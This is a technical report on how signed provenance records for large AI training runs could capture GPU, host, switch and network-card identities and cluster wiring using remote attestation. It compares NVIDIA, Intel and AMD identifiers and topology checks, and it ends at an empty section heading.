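# Recording accelerator identity and cluster topology in model training provenance

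## Training provenance and the hardware behind a large run

A provenance record for an AI model is a signed document that states who produced the model, from what inputs and by what process. Software suppliers already issue such records for compiled programs, and customers can use them to check that a program came from the published source code. For a trained model, the record describes the origin of a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A large checkpoint can be terabytes in size, and nobody can tell from the weights which machines computed them.

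Suppose a hospital group buys a checkpoint from a developer who promised that all training on the group's patient records would take place in one named data centre, on machines that hid the records from the data centre's staff. An auditor checking that promise would start with only the developer's word and the checkpoint file. In *Atlas*, an Intel Labs proposal for verifiable records of model production, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) list the questions that buyers and auditors ask, including whether the hardware and software matched the specification and whether a contractor followed the agreed training procedure. One reason they give for asking is that a firm that trains models for others can cut its costs by shortening or omitting steps. Their two case studies were fine-tuning jobs (further training of an existing model) on models that need far less hardware than a cluster of thousands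 of chips.

### The signed statement

Two open specifications, in-toto and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), provide a format. The in-toto framework is a general one for recording the steps of a software supply chain. SLSA prescribes what a record of a software build should contain and recommends using in-toto's format for that record.

An in-toto statement is a JSON document whose subject lists artifacts and whose predicate holds claims about them. The statement sits inside an envelope, and a signature on the envelope ties it to the holder of a particular key, as SLSA's *Software attestations* describes. Each artifact in the subject carries a digest, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters a single bit. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, files are matched by digest alone and their names are optional. A buyer can therefore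 check the files that arrived by hashing them and looking for the results in the subject, even if the files have been renamed. The subject can list many files, which suits large models because each GPU saves its own part of the training state. In the run that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes, each GPU saved between 1 MB and 4 GB.

SLSA provenance is the in-toto predicate that describes a build, with separate fields for the inputs, the builder and the run. The builder carries out the build, and readers have to trust it to record the build faithfully. SLSA's stricter levels require the builder to generate the record itself and to keep the signing key away from the people who write the build steps.

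This works well when the builder is an outside service that runs builds for thousands of unrelated projects. But a large AI developer may well train on a cluster it operates itself. The builder and the seller are then the same firm, and its signature on the statement only repeats the firm's own claim. SLSA explicitly excludes producers who intentionally ship malicious software from its scope. A buyer who wants more than the seller's word needs a signature from a key the seller does not control, and recent data-centre processors and GPUs contain such keys.

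### Evidence from the hardware

Remote attestation is a protocol in which hardware signs measurements of its own state so that a distant party can check them. The distant party first sends a challenge containing a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with a recording of an earlier exchange. The device then supplies its measurements, which are hashes of its firmware and settings and, for a virtual machine, of the software it booted. Much of this hashing happens at start-up, before the challenge. The hardware signs the measurements together with the random number, using a key that a chain of certificates ties to the manufacturer. Finally, the distant party checks the signature and certificates and compares the measurements with reference values for firmware and software that it accepts.

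In the attestation architecture of the RFC Editor's *RFC 9334*, a device produces evidence, a verifier appraises it, and a relying party acts on the result. The verifier and the relying party can be separate, so a hospital group need not understand GPU firmware if it trusts a verifier who does. NVIDIA offers a verification service for its own GPUs, and describes GPU attestation as cryptographic proof that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. The hospital group wants to know much more, because the same proof would hold for a genuine GPU in any building, working on any model.

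Two kinds of protected machine matter for training, the first of which is the confidential VM. A virtual machine (VM) is a computer defined in software, and one physical server can host several under the control of a program called a hypervisor. Whoever runs the hypervisor can ordinarily read the memory of every VM on the server. In a confidential VM, the processor encrypts and isolates that memory, so the server's operator can halt the VM but cannot read or alter its contents. Intel sells this feature as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP, and both can attest to the VM they protect.

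A GPU in confidential mode extends the protection to the accelerator. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how such a GPU encrypts its traffic with the CPU and blocks the debugging and management paths that an operator could otherwise use to reach a tenant's data. They write that programs run only after attestation succeeds. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), however, the driver refuses work only until a "ready" flag is set, which the user can do by hand or through the attestation software. A record that a job ran in confidential mode therefore doesn't prove that anyone attested the GPU beforehand. The provenance record has to include the attestation evidence, or at least a hash of it.

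### One build machine, or two thousand servers

This kind of provenance record fits ordinary software builds fairly well. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins et al., 2025) describes a system that starts a fresh, isolated virtual machine for each build, downloads the source code and hashes it before any of the project's own scripts can run. The system then runs the build in a sandbox and hashes the resulting program. The hardware signs a single document covering the boot image, the source and the output, and the system destroys the machine. The process added 42 seconds of start-up time and made the build itself about 14 per cent longer.

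The sandbox is needed because the hardware's measurements stop at boot. They would not change if a build script tampered with the machine later, so a small trusted program has to keep the source hash out of the script's reach until the build ends. A training run has the same gap, and it lasts much longer.

SLSA similarly requires, at its highest current build level, that every build run in a fresh environment and leave nothing behind for the next one. In such cases the hardware record covers a single short-lived machine, with hardly any topology to describe.

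Meta, by contrast, published a lot about the cluster that trained its largest Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes pre-training on up to 16,384 GPUs, eight to a server. The GPUs in a server exchanged data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast short-range connection, while traffic between servers crossed an Ethernet network with three layers of switches. The bottom layer joined the two servers in a rack, the middle layer joined 192 racks into a pod of 3,072 GPUs, and the top layer joined eight pods into a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs. The network gave every GPU full bandwidth to the others in its pod, but could carry only about a seventh of that between pods.

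The engineers divided the model to suit these connections. In the main 16,384-GPU configuration, eight GPUs shared the work on each section of the model, and because they had to exchange data constantly, it made sense to put them in a single server. Sixteen such groups formed a pipeline through the whole model, and 128 pipelines worked in parallel on different data. Cluster topology, meaning which accelerators, switches and servers took part and how they were connected, therefore directly affected how the computation ran. It also affects whether a claimed run is plausible, because the same number of GPUs without fast links could hardly have trained one model together at a useful speed.

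Meta's published configurations include a stage on 8,192 GPUs as well as stages on 16,384, so the run has no single GPU count. The cluster was larger still, and the run never used a third of it.

A scheduler decides which servers a job receives, and it has to do so repeatedly during a long run. *TrainMover* (2024) reports that language-model jobs commonly use tens to hundreds of thousands of GPUs for weeks to months, and at that size interruptions are frequent. Meta counted 466 in 54 days, about one every 2.8 hours. Of these, 47 were planned, and the engineers attributed roughly 78 per cent of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The GPUs work in lockstep, so a single GPU failure may force the entire job to restart.

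A training job may restart on different servers from the ones it was using before. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that, when it cannot quickly find a faulty machine, evicts the whole group under suspicion and brings in standby machines that have already passed their self-checks. One job on about 1,000 GPUs went through 28 runs in ten days. Engineers also stop jobs to change code or data, which happened 9,582 times over three months on ByteDance's platform and made up 17 per cent of all recorded incidents. The paper also describes a late stage of training, on long documents, in which the number of machines grows by design.

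SLSA defines the build environment of a distributed build as the collection of all the machines, containers or virtual machines that run its steps. This is probably enough for a compiler farm that finishes within the hour. But in a training run, the collection changes every few days or hours, the code changes too, and the final checkpoint depends on work by machines that left the job weeks earlier.

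### A run to reason with

From here on, this report uses a hypothetical run as its example, with 16,384 GPUs, the same size as Meta's, but with every server in confidential mode.

| | In one node | In the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 8 | 16,384 |
| NVSwitches | 4 | 8,192 |
| Confidential VMs | 1 | 2,048 |

A node is one server, and an NVSwitch is the chip that links the GPUs inside it over NVLink. The proportions come from NVIDIA's Hopper generation of GPUs, for which NVIDIA supports protected multi-GPU work only in air-cooled servers where eight GPUs and four NVSwitches all belong to one virtual machine. The sample output in NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* begins with a count of eight GPUs and four switches. The run has 26,624 devices and virtual machines that can each produce evidence, compared with one in Hugenroth and colleagues' build.

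The example is hypothetical because of the network between the nodes. Large clusters rely heavily on GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card move data straight into and out of GPU memory, but NVIDIA lists it as incompatible with confidential computing on these systems. Without it, traffic between nodes has to pass through the host computer's memory, which is slower, and a developer would be reluctant to accept the slowdown for months. Protection inside the node is also incomplete. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, data crosses NVLink unencrypted on Hopper, whereas the later Blackwell generation encrypts it.

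These limits apply to one generation of hardware and are changing. NVIDIA advertises confidential computing across an entire rack for its Vera Rubin NVL72 system, which holds 72 GPUs. The example's 16,384 GPUs would fill about 228 such racks. The programme of the CC Summit (2026) lists a June talk on attesting a rack's GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system, and on NVIDIA's confidential computing across several nodes. Newer equipment would change the counts in the table, but someone would still have to combine thousands of separate pieces of evidence into a record of one run.

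Chips can sign for their own identity and firmware, but the evidence that 2,048 servers worked on the same model, and for how long, may come from the developer's scheduler logs, which no manufacturer's key protects. Recording hardware details can also reveal information about the developer. With a full list of device identities, a competitor could compare the records of two checkpoints, count the GPUs they share and begin to estimate how much hardware the developer has. No published standard addresses which hardware facts from a distributed training run a reader can rely on, or what recording them reveals.

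## The identities that GPUs, confidential VMs and network devices carry

Besides its GPUs, NVSwitches and confidential VM, each node of the example run has one or two host processors and several network cards. Nearly all of these parts have an identifier. The hospital group's auditor might use these identifiers to check that the record lists 16,384 different GPUs, or that the machine that attested in March is the one that attested again in May. The first check requires a value that differs between devices, and the second requires one that stays the same over time. Many values in attestation evidence fail one of these requirements, usually because they describe a whole product line or change with firmware updates.

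### The key inside an NVIDIA GPU

When NVIDIA makes a GPU, it burns a secret key into fuses on the chip, which nobody can rewrite. NVIDIA has published only a general overview of what happens next. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the rest by modifying the open-source parts of the driver and recording its exchanges with an H100 GPU. They call the fused key the Device Identity Key and conclude that only one security processor inside the GPU can read it. A 2023 NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents describe different internal processors as handling attestation, but this matters little for a provenance record because both processors are inside the chip.

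The GPU signs its attestation reports with a separate attestation key, which it derives from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware. It then uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. A verifier receives a chain of five certificates. The attestation certificate is at the bottom, and the device identity certificate above it shows that NVIDIA issued this chip's identity key. The other three belong to the authority that provisioned the chip, to the GPU model and to NVIDIA's root.

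The GPU supplies only its attestation and device identity certificates, and the driver supplies the rest of the certificate chain. Because an attacker could have tampered with the driver, the verifier discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy. It also checks with NVIDIA whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked.

After checking the certificate chain, the verifier requests the attestation report. According to Gu and colleagues, this contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of one component, and a block of data that gives the driver and firmware versions. The verifier uses the versions to download NVIDIA's list of acceptable hashes and compares them with the hashes in the report. The same list serves every GPU with that firmware, so the hashes are of little use for telling GPUs apart. The certificates identify the device, so a developer who archived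 the reports but discarded the certificate chains would lose the record of its identity.

The identity key should last as long as the chip, but the attestation key probably lasts only until the firmware it is derived from changes. NVIDIA usually ships some of the GPU's firmware inside driver releases, so a routine driver update during a three-month run might give every GPU in the cluster a new attestation key. An auditor who counted attestation keys could then find 32,768 on 16,384 GPUs. Counting device identity certificates avoids this problem.

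### The claims in NVIDIA's tokens

Most verifiers will send the raw evidence to a verification service, which checks it and returns a token, a signed list of claims about each device. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists several dozen claims for each GPU, most of which are the results of checks. Only a few help identify anything. The values below come from a sample token that Intel (2026) published for Trust Authority, its verification service, which can verify NVIDIA GPUs as well as Intel processors.

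| Claim | Sample value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| ueid | a 48-digit number | the individual GPU |
| hwmodel | GB100 | the chip model |
| oemid | 5703 | the manufacturer of the firmware |
| driver version | 590.48.01 | the driver |
| VBIOS version | 97.00.D9.00.35 | the GPU's start-up firmware |

The sample shows two GPUs in full, with 30 claims each, and only the ueid differs between them. The token also labels them "GPU-0" and "GPU-1", but these labels are positions in the request, and every eight-GPU node will have a GPU-0.

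UEID stands for universal entity ID. RFC 9711, the general standard for attestation tokens, defines it as a permanent identifier for one manufactured device, like a serial number. NVIDIA's page gives the name and data type but not the source of the number. A 48-digit decimal number is about as long as the largest serial number a standard certificate allows, so NVIDIA may be taking it from one of the GPU's certificates. If it comes from the attestation certificate, a firmware update could change the ueid, contrary to the standard. A cautious developer would record a hash of the device identity certificate next to the ueid, at least until NVIDIA documents how it derives the number.

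Version 1.0 of the claims also includes a GPU UUID, both for the verifier that customers run and for NVIDIA's remote service. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 omit it, although schedulers and monitoring tools generally refer to a GPU by its UUID. To match version 3.0 tokens with the scheduler's logs later, a developer would have to record each GPU's UUID and ueid together when the node attests. That match would depend on the developer's software, because the newer tokens contain nothing to confirm it.

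Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs per request, so the example run needs one request per node, or 2,048 in all. In what Intel calls composite attestation, the request also includes evidence for the confidential VM. By default, Intel checks the VM's evidence itself, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA, and includes NVIDIA's claims in its own signed token. Intel's signature therefore adds no independent check of the GPU's identity.

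Some of this evidence expires or can change after training. The GPU certificates in the sample expire in the last second of 9999, the conventional date for a certificate with no fixed end, but the certificates behind NVIDIA's reference hashes expire in October and December 2027. NVIDIA could also revoke a device's certificate at any time. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes a service that reports the current status of a device identity certificate, so its answer in 2029 may differ from its answer at the time of training. A record that people may want to check years later should include the status responses and reference values that the original verifier used.

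### Intel hosts and the PPID

The host processor has an identity separate from those of the GPUs and any VM on it. On an Intel server, a confidential VM can obtain a TDX quote, which is a signed description of the VM. The quote contains hashes of what the VM booted, some of its settings, the version of Intel's TDX software and 64 bytes that the VM can set to any value, usually the verifier's random number or a hash of a public key. These fields don't identify the physical machine.

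The certificates behind the quote's signature identify the host. An Intel component on the host signs the quote with a key generated there, and a second component certifies that key with a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). Intel issues a certificate for the PCK, and quotes normally include it. The PCK certificate contains the platform provisioning ID (PPID), a 16-byte value for one host platform, and a code for the processor family and model, which many servers share.

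The PCK depends on the platform's security version, so Intel issues new PCK certificates as firmware updates come out. The PPID doesn't depend on the security version, and registries of known machines can use it for look-ups. Intel treats the processors in a multi-processor machine as one platform, and resetting the platform's attestation keys can give the same hardware a new platform identity, so the PPID isn't quite a serial number for the server. If a PPID disappears during a run, the developer may have removed the server or only repaired it.

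### AMD hosts, the VCEK and the VLEK

AMD's SEV-SNP places the host processor's identity directly in the attestation report. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) defines a 64-byte field, CHIP_ID, for an identifier unique to the processor. The operator can mask the identifier, which fills the field with zeros. CHIP_ID also identifies a single chip rather than a whole server, and a server can have more than one. Gu and colleagues, for example, ran their experiments on a machine with two AMD processors and eight H100s. If a similar node were recorded by CHIP_ID alone, its recorded identity might change when a technician replaced one processor and left everything else in place.

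The processor normally signs the report with its Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). It derives this key from secrets unique to the chip and from the version numbers of its security firmware, so each combination of chip and firmware level has a different VCEK. AMD certifies the key through an intermediate certificate and a root certificate, both specific to the processor generation. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), the VCEK certificate contains the product name, the firmware levels and the chip's hardware ID, which is 64 bytes long on the Milan, Genoa and Siena generations and 8 bytes on Turin and later ones.

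AMD creates a new VCEK certificate for each request, valid for seven years and always with the serial number zero. Certificates downloaded in different weeks for the same processor and firmware will therefore have different dates and different hashes. Hashing the device identity certificate is a sensible way to identify an NVIDIA GPU in a provenance record, but hashing the VCEK certificate could make one AMD processor look like several. The hardware ID inside the VCEK certificate is the value to use.

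The VCEK can also change at a different time from a firmware update. The operator's hypervisor sets the firmware level from which the processor derives this signing key, up to the level installed. AMD allows this so that an operator can install an update and keep signing with the old key until its customers have fetched the new certificates.

A cloud provider that enrols with AMD can use a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) instead of the VCEK. AMD holds a secret seed for each enrolled provider. To set up a machine, the provider sends AMD the CHIP_ID, and AMD returns key material that only that chip can unwrap. All the provider's processors of the same generation and firmware level then sign with the same key.

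AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) specifies a certificate with a field for the cloud provider but none for the hardware ID. A VLEK signature therefore shows that a report came from a genuine AMD processor belonging to a particular cloud provider, but not which of that provider's similar machines signed it. This can help protect privacy, but it makes hosts harder to count. A report signed with a VLEK may still identify the chip, because a separate setting controls whether the report's CHIP_ID field is masked.

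By default, a VM can choose either key if the VLEK is loaded, but the hypervisor can forbid it to use the VCEK. Another setting stops the processor from signing with either key. The report then has zeros in place of a signature and cannot serve as evidence. In the example run, a developer with its own AMD servers would normally use VCEKs, while one that rents the same servers from a cloud might have to use the VLEK.

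### The VM and its host

Host identifiers describe the underlying machine, so they don't show an auditor what software a node ran or whether it was still the same VM after an interruption.

The launch measurement identifies the software a VM starts with. On an AMD machine, the processor's firmware adds the VM's initial memory to a running hash as the hypervisor loads it. The final 384-bit value goes into every attestation report for that VM. Intel's TDX quote has a similar launch hash, plus several registers that the VM's software can extend as it boots and runs.

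Identical VMs have identical launch measurements. The 2,048 VMs of the example run would presumably all start from one image with the same settings, and 2,048 matching measurements would reassure an auditor who had approved that image. But the auditor could not tell from the measurements alone how many VMs existed, because a developer could produce the same 2,048 values by repeatedly requesting a report from a single VM.

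AMD's report identifies each VM in a separate field, REPORT_ID. The firmware generates this 256-bit value for each VM and keeps it for as long as the VM exists, even when an operator moves the VM to another host. The launch measurement would also stay the same after such a move, but the CHIP_ID would change. IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft format for reference values, classes REPORT_ID as an instance, meaning one particular VM, and the CHIP_ID or the cloud provider's ID as a group to which that VM belongs.

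If the operator destroys a VM and launches it again, the new one has a new REPORT_ID. Restarting a training job inside a running VM doesn't change the REPORT_ID, so an auditor can't use it to count job restarts. A TDX quote has no comparable field, so a VM on an Intel host that needs its own identity has to generate a key when it starts and put a hash of the public key in the quote's 64 free bytes.

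Since October 2024, AMD has also allowed the host to request a VM's attestation report without the VM's involvement. These reports carry a marker that distinguishes them, and they contain zeros in place of the verifier's random number, which the VM would normally supply. An operator could collect such reports from 2,048 nodes without changing the training software. The reports would identify each VM and host but would not show when the operator requested them.

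Cloud providers also assign identifiers to VMs. Amazon's EC2 service, for example, gives each VM an instance ID and provides a signed document with that ID, the machine type and the region. The document helps an auditor by connecting the VM to a customer account and a bill. However, it comes from the provider's management software, and no key in the processor backs it. An EC2 instance also keeps its ID when the customer stops and restarts it, which usually moves it to different hardware. Finding the same instance ID in records from March and May is therefore poor evidence that the same server did the work.

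### Switches and network cards

The four NVSwitches in each Hopper node have identities much like those of the GPUs. NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* lists a ueid, a hardware model, a manufacturer ID and a firmware version. Version 3.0 can also include PDIs, the identifiers GPUs and NVSwitches use for each other.

In NVIDIA's newer rack-scale systems, the NVSwitches sit in their own trays. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes the GB200 switch tray, where two NVSwitches, the management controller, a programmable logic chip and the start-up firmware of the tray's control processor each have an external root of trust. This is a small security chip that stores the identity key and signs hashes of the firmware next to it. The certificate therefore belongs to the security chip rather than to the NVSwitch itself. NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* adds that these chips accept only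 certificates under NVIDIA's root, so an operator can't replace NVIDIA as the issuer.

A remote verifier collects the signatures through the tray's management controller, which requires a login. The controller lists components under names like "ERoT_NVSwitch_0". These names refer to positions and are the same in every tray, so a developer who wants to record individual switches also has to fetch the certificate chains.

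The control processor in the tray also has a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many ordinary computers. It signs hashes of the boot software and settings with a key that NVIDIA installs before shipping. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* describes four levels of certificate for this key, from NVIDIA's identity root down through an authority at the factory that provisioned the tray. The TPM's own manufacturer separately certifies an endorsement key, which can only decrypt and proves that a particular TPM is present. The TPM is unusual among the devices here because a company other than NVIDIA also vouches for part of its identity.

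Such chains also contain product information. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* publishes an intermediate certificate for the switch trays of the Vera Rubin generation. The certificate's name gives the product line, and there are at least four issuing authorities beneath it. Anyone who sees the chain can therefore tell what kind of equipment it came from, even without the individual tray's certificate.

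Traffic between nodes goes through network cards, and some of these can attest. NVIDIA lists support in its ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 cards and in BlueField-3, which is a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with processors of its own that can take over work from the host. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes a chain of six certificates, numbered from L1 at the root to L6:

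- L1 to L3 belong to NVIDIA's authorities and come with the device's software image.
- NVIDIA writes L4 into protected memory during production.
- The card creates L5 and L6 each time it boots and keeps them in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. L5 contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first piece of updatable firmware, and L6 contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards.

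The L6 key signs the card's measurements. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describes the same pattern for that card. Only L4 is both specific to the device and fixed at the factory, so it is the natural counterpart of the GPU's device identity certificate. A hash of L6 would be a bad way to identify the card over a long run, because the card makes a new L6 certificate at every boot.

Both cards also have room for certificate chains from the customer. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-centre hardware designs, has a specification for this, which lets a company with its own certificate authority certify a key inside a device that someone else made. A cloud provider could certify every card it owns this way. Each certificate would identify both the card and its operator, which NVIDIA's chain can't do because NVIDIA issues it before it knows where the card will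 end up. The auditor would then have to trust the operator's certificate authority.

No standard way to record all these devices in one document has been settled yet. *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) proposes a common format for GPUs, network cards and other devices attached to a confidential VM. Each device's name comes from its certificate, and the example given consists of a manufacturer, a product and a ten-digit serial number. Older devices that can't attest are identified by their address on the computer's internal bus, together with their vendor and product codes. Such an entry would look the same for the equivalent slot in all 2,048 nodes. Because the draft uses the same format for both kinds of device, a reader would have to notice which entries are backed by a certificate.

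### Accelerators from other makers

AMD's Instinct GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips also train large models. The SEV-SNP identifiers above belong to AMD's server processors, and a host's VCEK certificate does not identify the Instinct GPUs in it. AMD's Linux driver documentation describes a unique ID for recent Instinct GPUs that stays with the GPU when it moves to another machine. An auditor who trusted the host's operator could count GPUs by these IDs. But software reads the ID and no key in the GPU signs it, so a dishonest operator could make up 16,384 of them.

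Amazon and Google mostly rent out their Trainium and TPU chips through their clouds. Amazon provides a signed document for each EC2 instance that includes the instance type, which implies the hardware. For example, a trn2.48xlarge instance has 16 Trainium2 chips. Google signs a comparable identity token for its VMs. Neither document has a field for an individual accelerator's key or serial number. The companies may well use device keys internally, but neither chip has a well-known public scheme like NVIDIA's, with a documented certificate chain and a list of claims for outside verifiers. A provenance record for a TPU or Trainium run would probably have to identify the operator and the type of machine, and rely on the operator's word about which individual devices were used.

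### The identifiers compared

| Identifier | Issuer | Lifetime | What changes it | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU device identity certificate | NVIDIA | Life of the chip | Replacing the GPU | One GPU |
| GPU attestation key | The GPU, which certifies it with its identity key | Until the measured firmware changes | Firmware update, possibly a driver update | One GPU with particular firmware |
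| ueid in NVIDIA tokens | NVIDIA | Permanent under the general standard | NVIDIA doesn't document this | One GPU or NVSwitch |
| GPU UUID (claims version 1.0 only) | NVIDIA | Life of the GPU | Replacing the GPU | One GPU |
| hwmodel | NVIDIA | Life of the chip | Replacing it with another model | A model |
| Driver and VBIOS versions | NVIDIA | Until the next update | Software or firmware update | A software version |
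| Intel PPID | Intel | Life of the platform identity | Resetting the platform's keys | One host platform |
| AMD CHIP_ID or hardware ID | AMD | Life of the chip | Replacing the processor; the operator can mask CHIP_ID | One processor |
| AMD VCEK | AMD | One firmware level; certificates last seven years | A new reported firmware level | One processor at one firmware level |
| AMD VLEK | AMD, for an enrolled cloud provider | One firmware level; certificates last seven years | A new reported firmware level | An operator |
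| Launch measurement | The host processor's firmware or TDX software | While the image and settings stay the same | A different image or launch setting | A VM configuration, which many VMs can share |
| AMD REPORT_ID | The host processor's firmware | Life of the VM | Launching a new VM | One VM |
| Cloud instance ID | The cloud provider | Until the customer deletes the instance | Creating a new instance | One VM in the provider's accounts |
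| GB200 NVSwitch certificate | NVIDIA | Life of the external security chip | Replacing that chip | One NVSwitch, through the chip beside it |
| BlueField-3 or ConnectX-9 L4 certificate | NVIDIA | Life of the card | Replacing the card | One network card |
| BlueField-3 or ConnectX-9 L6 certificate | The card itself | Until the next boot | Restarting the card | One card in one boot session |
| Customer certificate on a network card | The customer | Set by the customer | The customer's own policy | One card and its operator |
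| Switch-tray TPM attestation key | NVIDIA | Life of the TPM | Replacing the TPM | One switch tray, through its TPM |
| Instinct unique ID | AMD, unsigned | Life of the GPU | Replacing the GPU, or a false entry by the operator | One GPU, if the host is honest |

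## How attestation shows which accelerators are wired together

An auditor with 16,384 GPU certificates and 8,192 NVSwitch certificates could count the devices in the example run but could not tell which were connected, because the same certificates could come from GPUs in scattered servers that never worked together. For Hopper servers, NVIDIA supplies a verifier that checks the connections inside each node, which are the shortest and fastest links in the cluster.

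### Checking one Hopper node

Protected PCIe (PPCIE) is the mode in which a Hopper server assigns all eight GPUs and all four NVSwitches to one confidential VM. In Hopper's ordinary confidential mode, a VM gets a single GPU and NVIDIA treats NVLink and the switches as untrusted, so a GPU would have to encrypt any data before sending it to another GPU. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the PPCIE verifier warns that this encryption can slow some jobs. PPCIE instead treats the NVLink connections as trusted and sends data over them unencrypted. Because the switches then handle readable data, a tenant has reason to check them as well as the GPUs. NVIDIA extended attestation to the switches when it released PPCIE for H100 and H200 servers.

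NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes the verifier's work in sixteen steps, which come down to these:

1. The verifier counts the GPUs and NVSwitches in the server.
2. It checks that each device has the right settings for confidential computing.
3. It collects evidence from the GPUs and attests them, either on the server itself or through NVIDIA's remote service.
4. If the GPUs pass, it collects evidence from the NVSwitches and attests them in the same way.
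5. If the switches pass, it checks the topology.
6. It sets the GPUs' ready flag and prints the results.

NVIDIA's documentation describes the topology check only as making sure that the devices are "securely connected in the expected configuration". It doesn't give the exact rule for deciding this, but an auditor could look for it in the public code repository that the installation instructions in NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* point to.

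In NVIDIA's sample run, the topology check appears only as a row marked "SUCCESS" in the closing table. A developer who archived only this table would have a record that the check passed, but not of the connections it checked. The run also uses one random number to challenge the GPUs and another to challenge the switches, so something else must show that the two sets of evidence belong to the same server.

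### The PDI lists

NVIDIA's attestation tokens can list the devices that a GPU or switch is connected to. Each NVSwitch has a PDI, which NVIDIA's claim pages expand as "physical data interface". According to NVIDIA's list of GPU claims, a GPU's token can include the PDIs of the switches it connects to. The switch claims include the switch's own PDI and the PDIs of the GPUs connected to it. These lists presumably come from the report that each device signs, which would make them much harder to forge than a log file.

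In a complete node, each of the eight GPUs lists four switches and each of the four switches lists eight GPUs. The resulting 64 entries record each of the 32 GPU-switch pairings twice, once from each side. The table shows what an auditor would find by comparing the lists in a few other cases. These results follow from the meaning of the claims, but NVIDIA's own test may be looser or stricter.

| Evidence presented for the node | Pairings reported from both sides | Entries without a match |
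|---|---|---|
| All 12 devices | 32 | None |
| One GPU missing | 28 | Each switch lists a GPU that supplied no evidence |
| One switch missing | 24 | Each GPU lists a switch that supplied no evidence |
| One GPU's evidence replaced with that of a GPU in another server | 28 | The foreign GPU lists four unknown switches, and the node's switches list an unknown GPU |
| One switch's evidence replaced with that of a switch in another server | 24 | The foreign switch lists eight unknown GPUs, and the node's GPUs list an unknown switch |

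A repair should look different from these substitutions. If a technician replaces a faulty GPU with a new one in the same position, the new GPU connects to the node's own switches, so all 32 pairings should match again, with only one GPU's identity changed.

The tokens support only part of the comparison, because version 3.0 has a claim for a switch's own PDI but none for a GPU's. From the tokens alone, an auditor can match every GPU's list to the four switches and check that all four switches list the same eight GPUs, but can't tell which of those eight PDIs belongs to which GPU token. The auditor could still detect a foreign GPU, because its list would contain the wrong switches. To match each PDI in the switches' lists to a GPU token, the auditor would need each GPU's own PDI from another source, perhaps the raw report.

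NVIDIA also marks the lists and the switch's own PDI as optional, and versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the claims omit them. A token can therefore pass every firmware and certificate check but contain nothing about wiring. A developer who wants topology in the provenance record has to request version 3.0 and confirm that the token includes the lists before the run begins.

Even a full set of lists leaves out details that affect speed. A GPU and a switch can share several NVLink connections, but the claims identify only the neighbour, so a GPU with some of its links down might produce the same list as a healthy one. Ordinary management software gives more detail. NVIDIA's *Validate the system topology/NVlink* shows a command that prints a grid of the GPUs and network cards in a server. The entry "NV18" between two GPUs means 18 NVLink connections join them, and other codes show how close each network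 card is to each GPU. However, the driver produces this grid, and no device signs it.

The lists also can't show that the twelve devices belong to the server the developer named. If someone presented a complete set of evidence from another genuine node, all 32 pairings would match.

### Who can read the traffic between GPUs

The hospital group wanted its records hidden from the data centre's staff, some of whom can open a server. PPCIE doesn't fully protect against them. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, Yifan-Tan asked whether a physical attack could expose data on NVLink. The reply confirmed that it could, but said the attacker would need an analyser for NVIDIA's proprietary protocol and would probably have to modify the circuit board, which might slow the link or corrupt data enough for the user to notice. It also called the mode an explicit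 trade-off between performance and security.

Blackwell removes most of the need for this trade-off. NVIDIA's HGX B200 and B300 servers support confidential computing across up to eight GPUs with NVLink encryption, according to the company's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs with and without protection on a server with eight B200s. Protection made training 10 to 13 per cent slower, which they attribute entirely to encrypted communication between GPUs. Small writes from one GPU to another took about four times as long. They report a bandwidth loss of about 10 per cent in collective operations, where many GPUs combine their results, but the speeds in their table for the most common operation (156 gigabytes per second with protection and 185 without)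 suggest about 16 per cent. They assumed NVIDIA's security guarantee holds and did not test it.

A slowdown of 10 per cent or more would add at least ten days to a 90-day run, so some developers will be tempted to turn the protection off. A provenance record should show whether they did. NVIDIA's version 3.0 GPU claims cover secure boot and debugging, but they don't include the confidential mode or whether NVLink traffic was encrypted. A reader would have to infer both from the GPU model, the measurements and the verifier the developer used.

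Better encryption may also come with less evidence of how the GPUs are wired together. NVIDIA documents the PPCIE topology check for Hopper, where tenants have to trust the switches. Its description of attestation on Blackwell mentions the GPU's report and the host processor's measurements, but not switches. If the GPUs encrypt their traffic, a tenant who only cares about secrecy has less reason to check which switches carried it, but an auditor who wants to know how the machine was built still has reason to check.

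### A rack as one system

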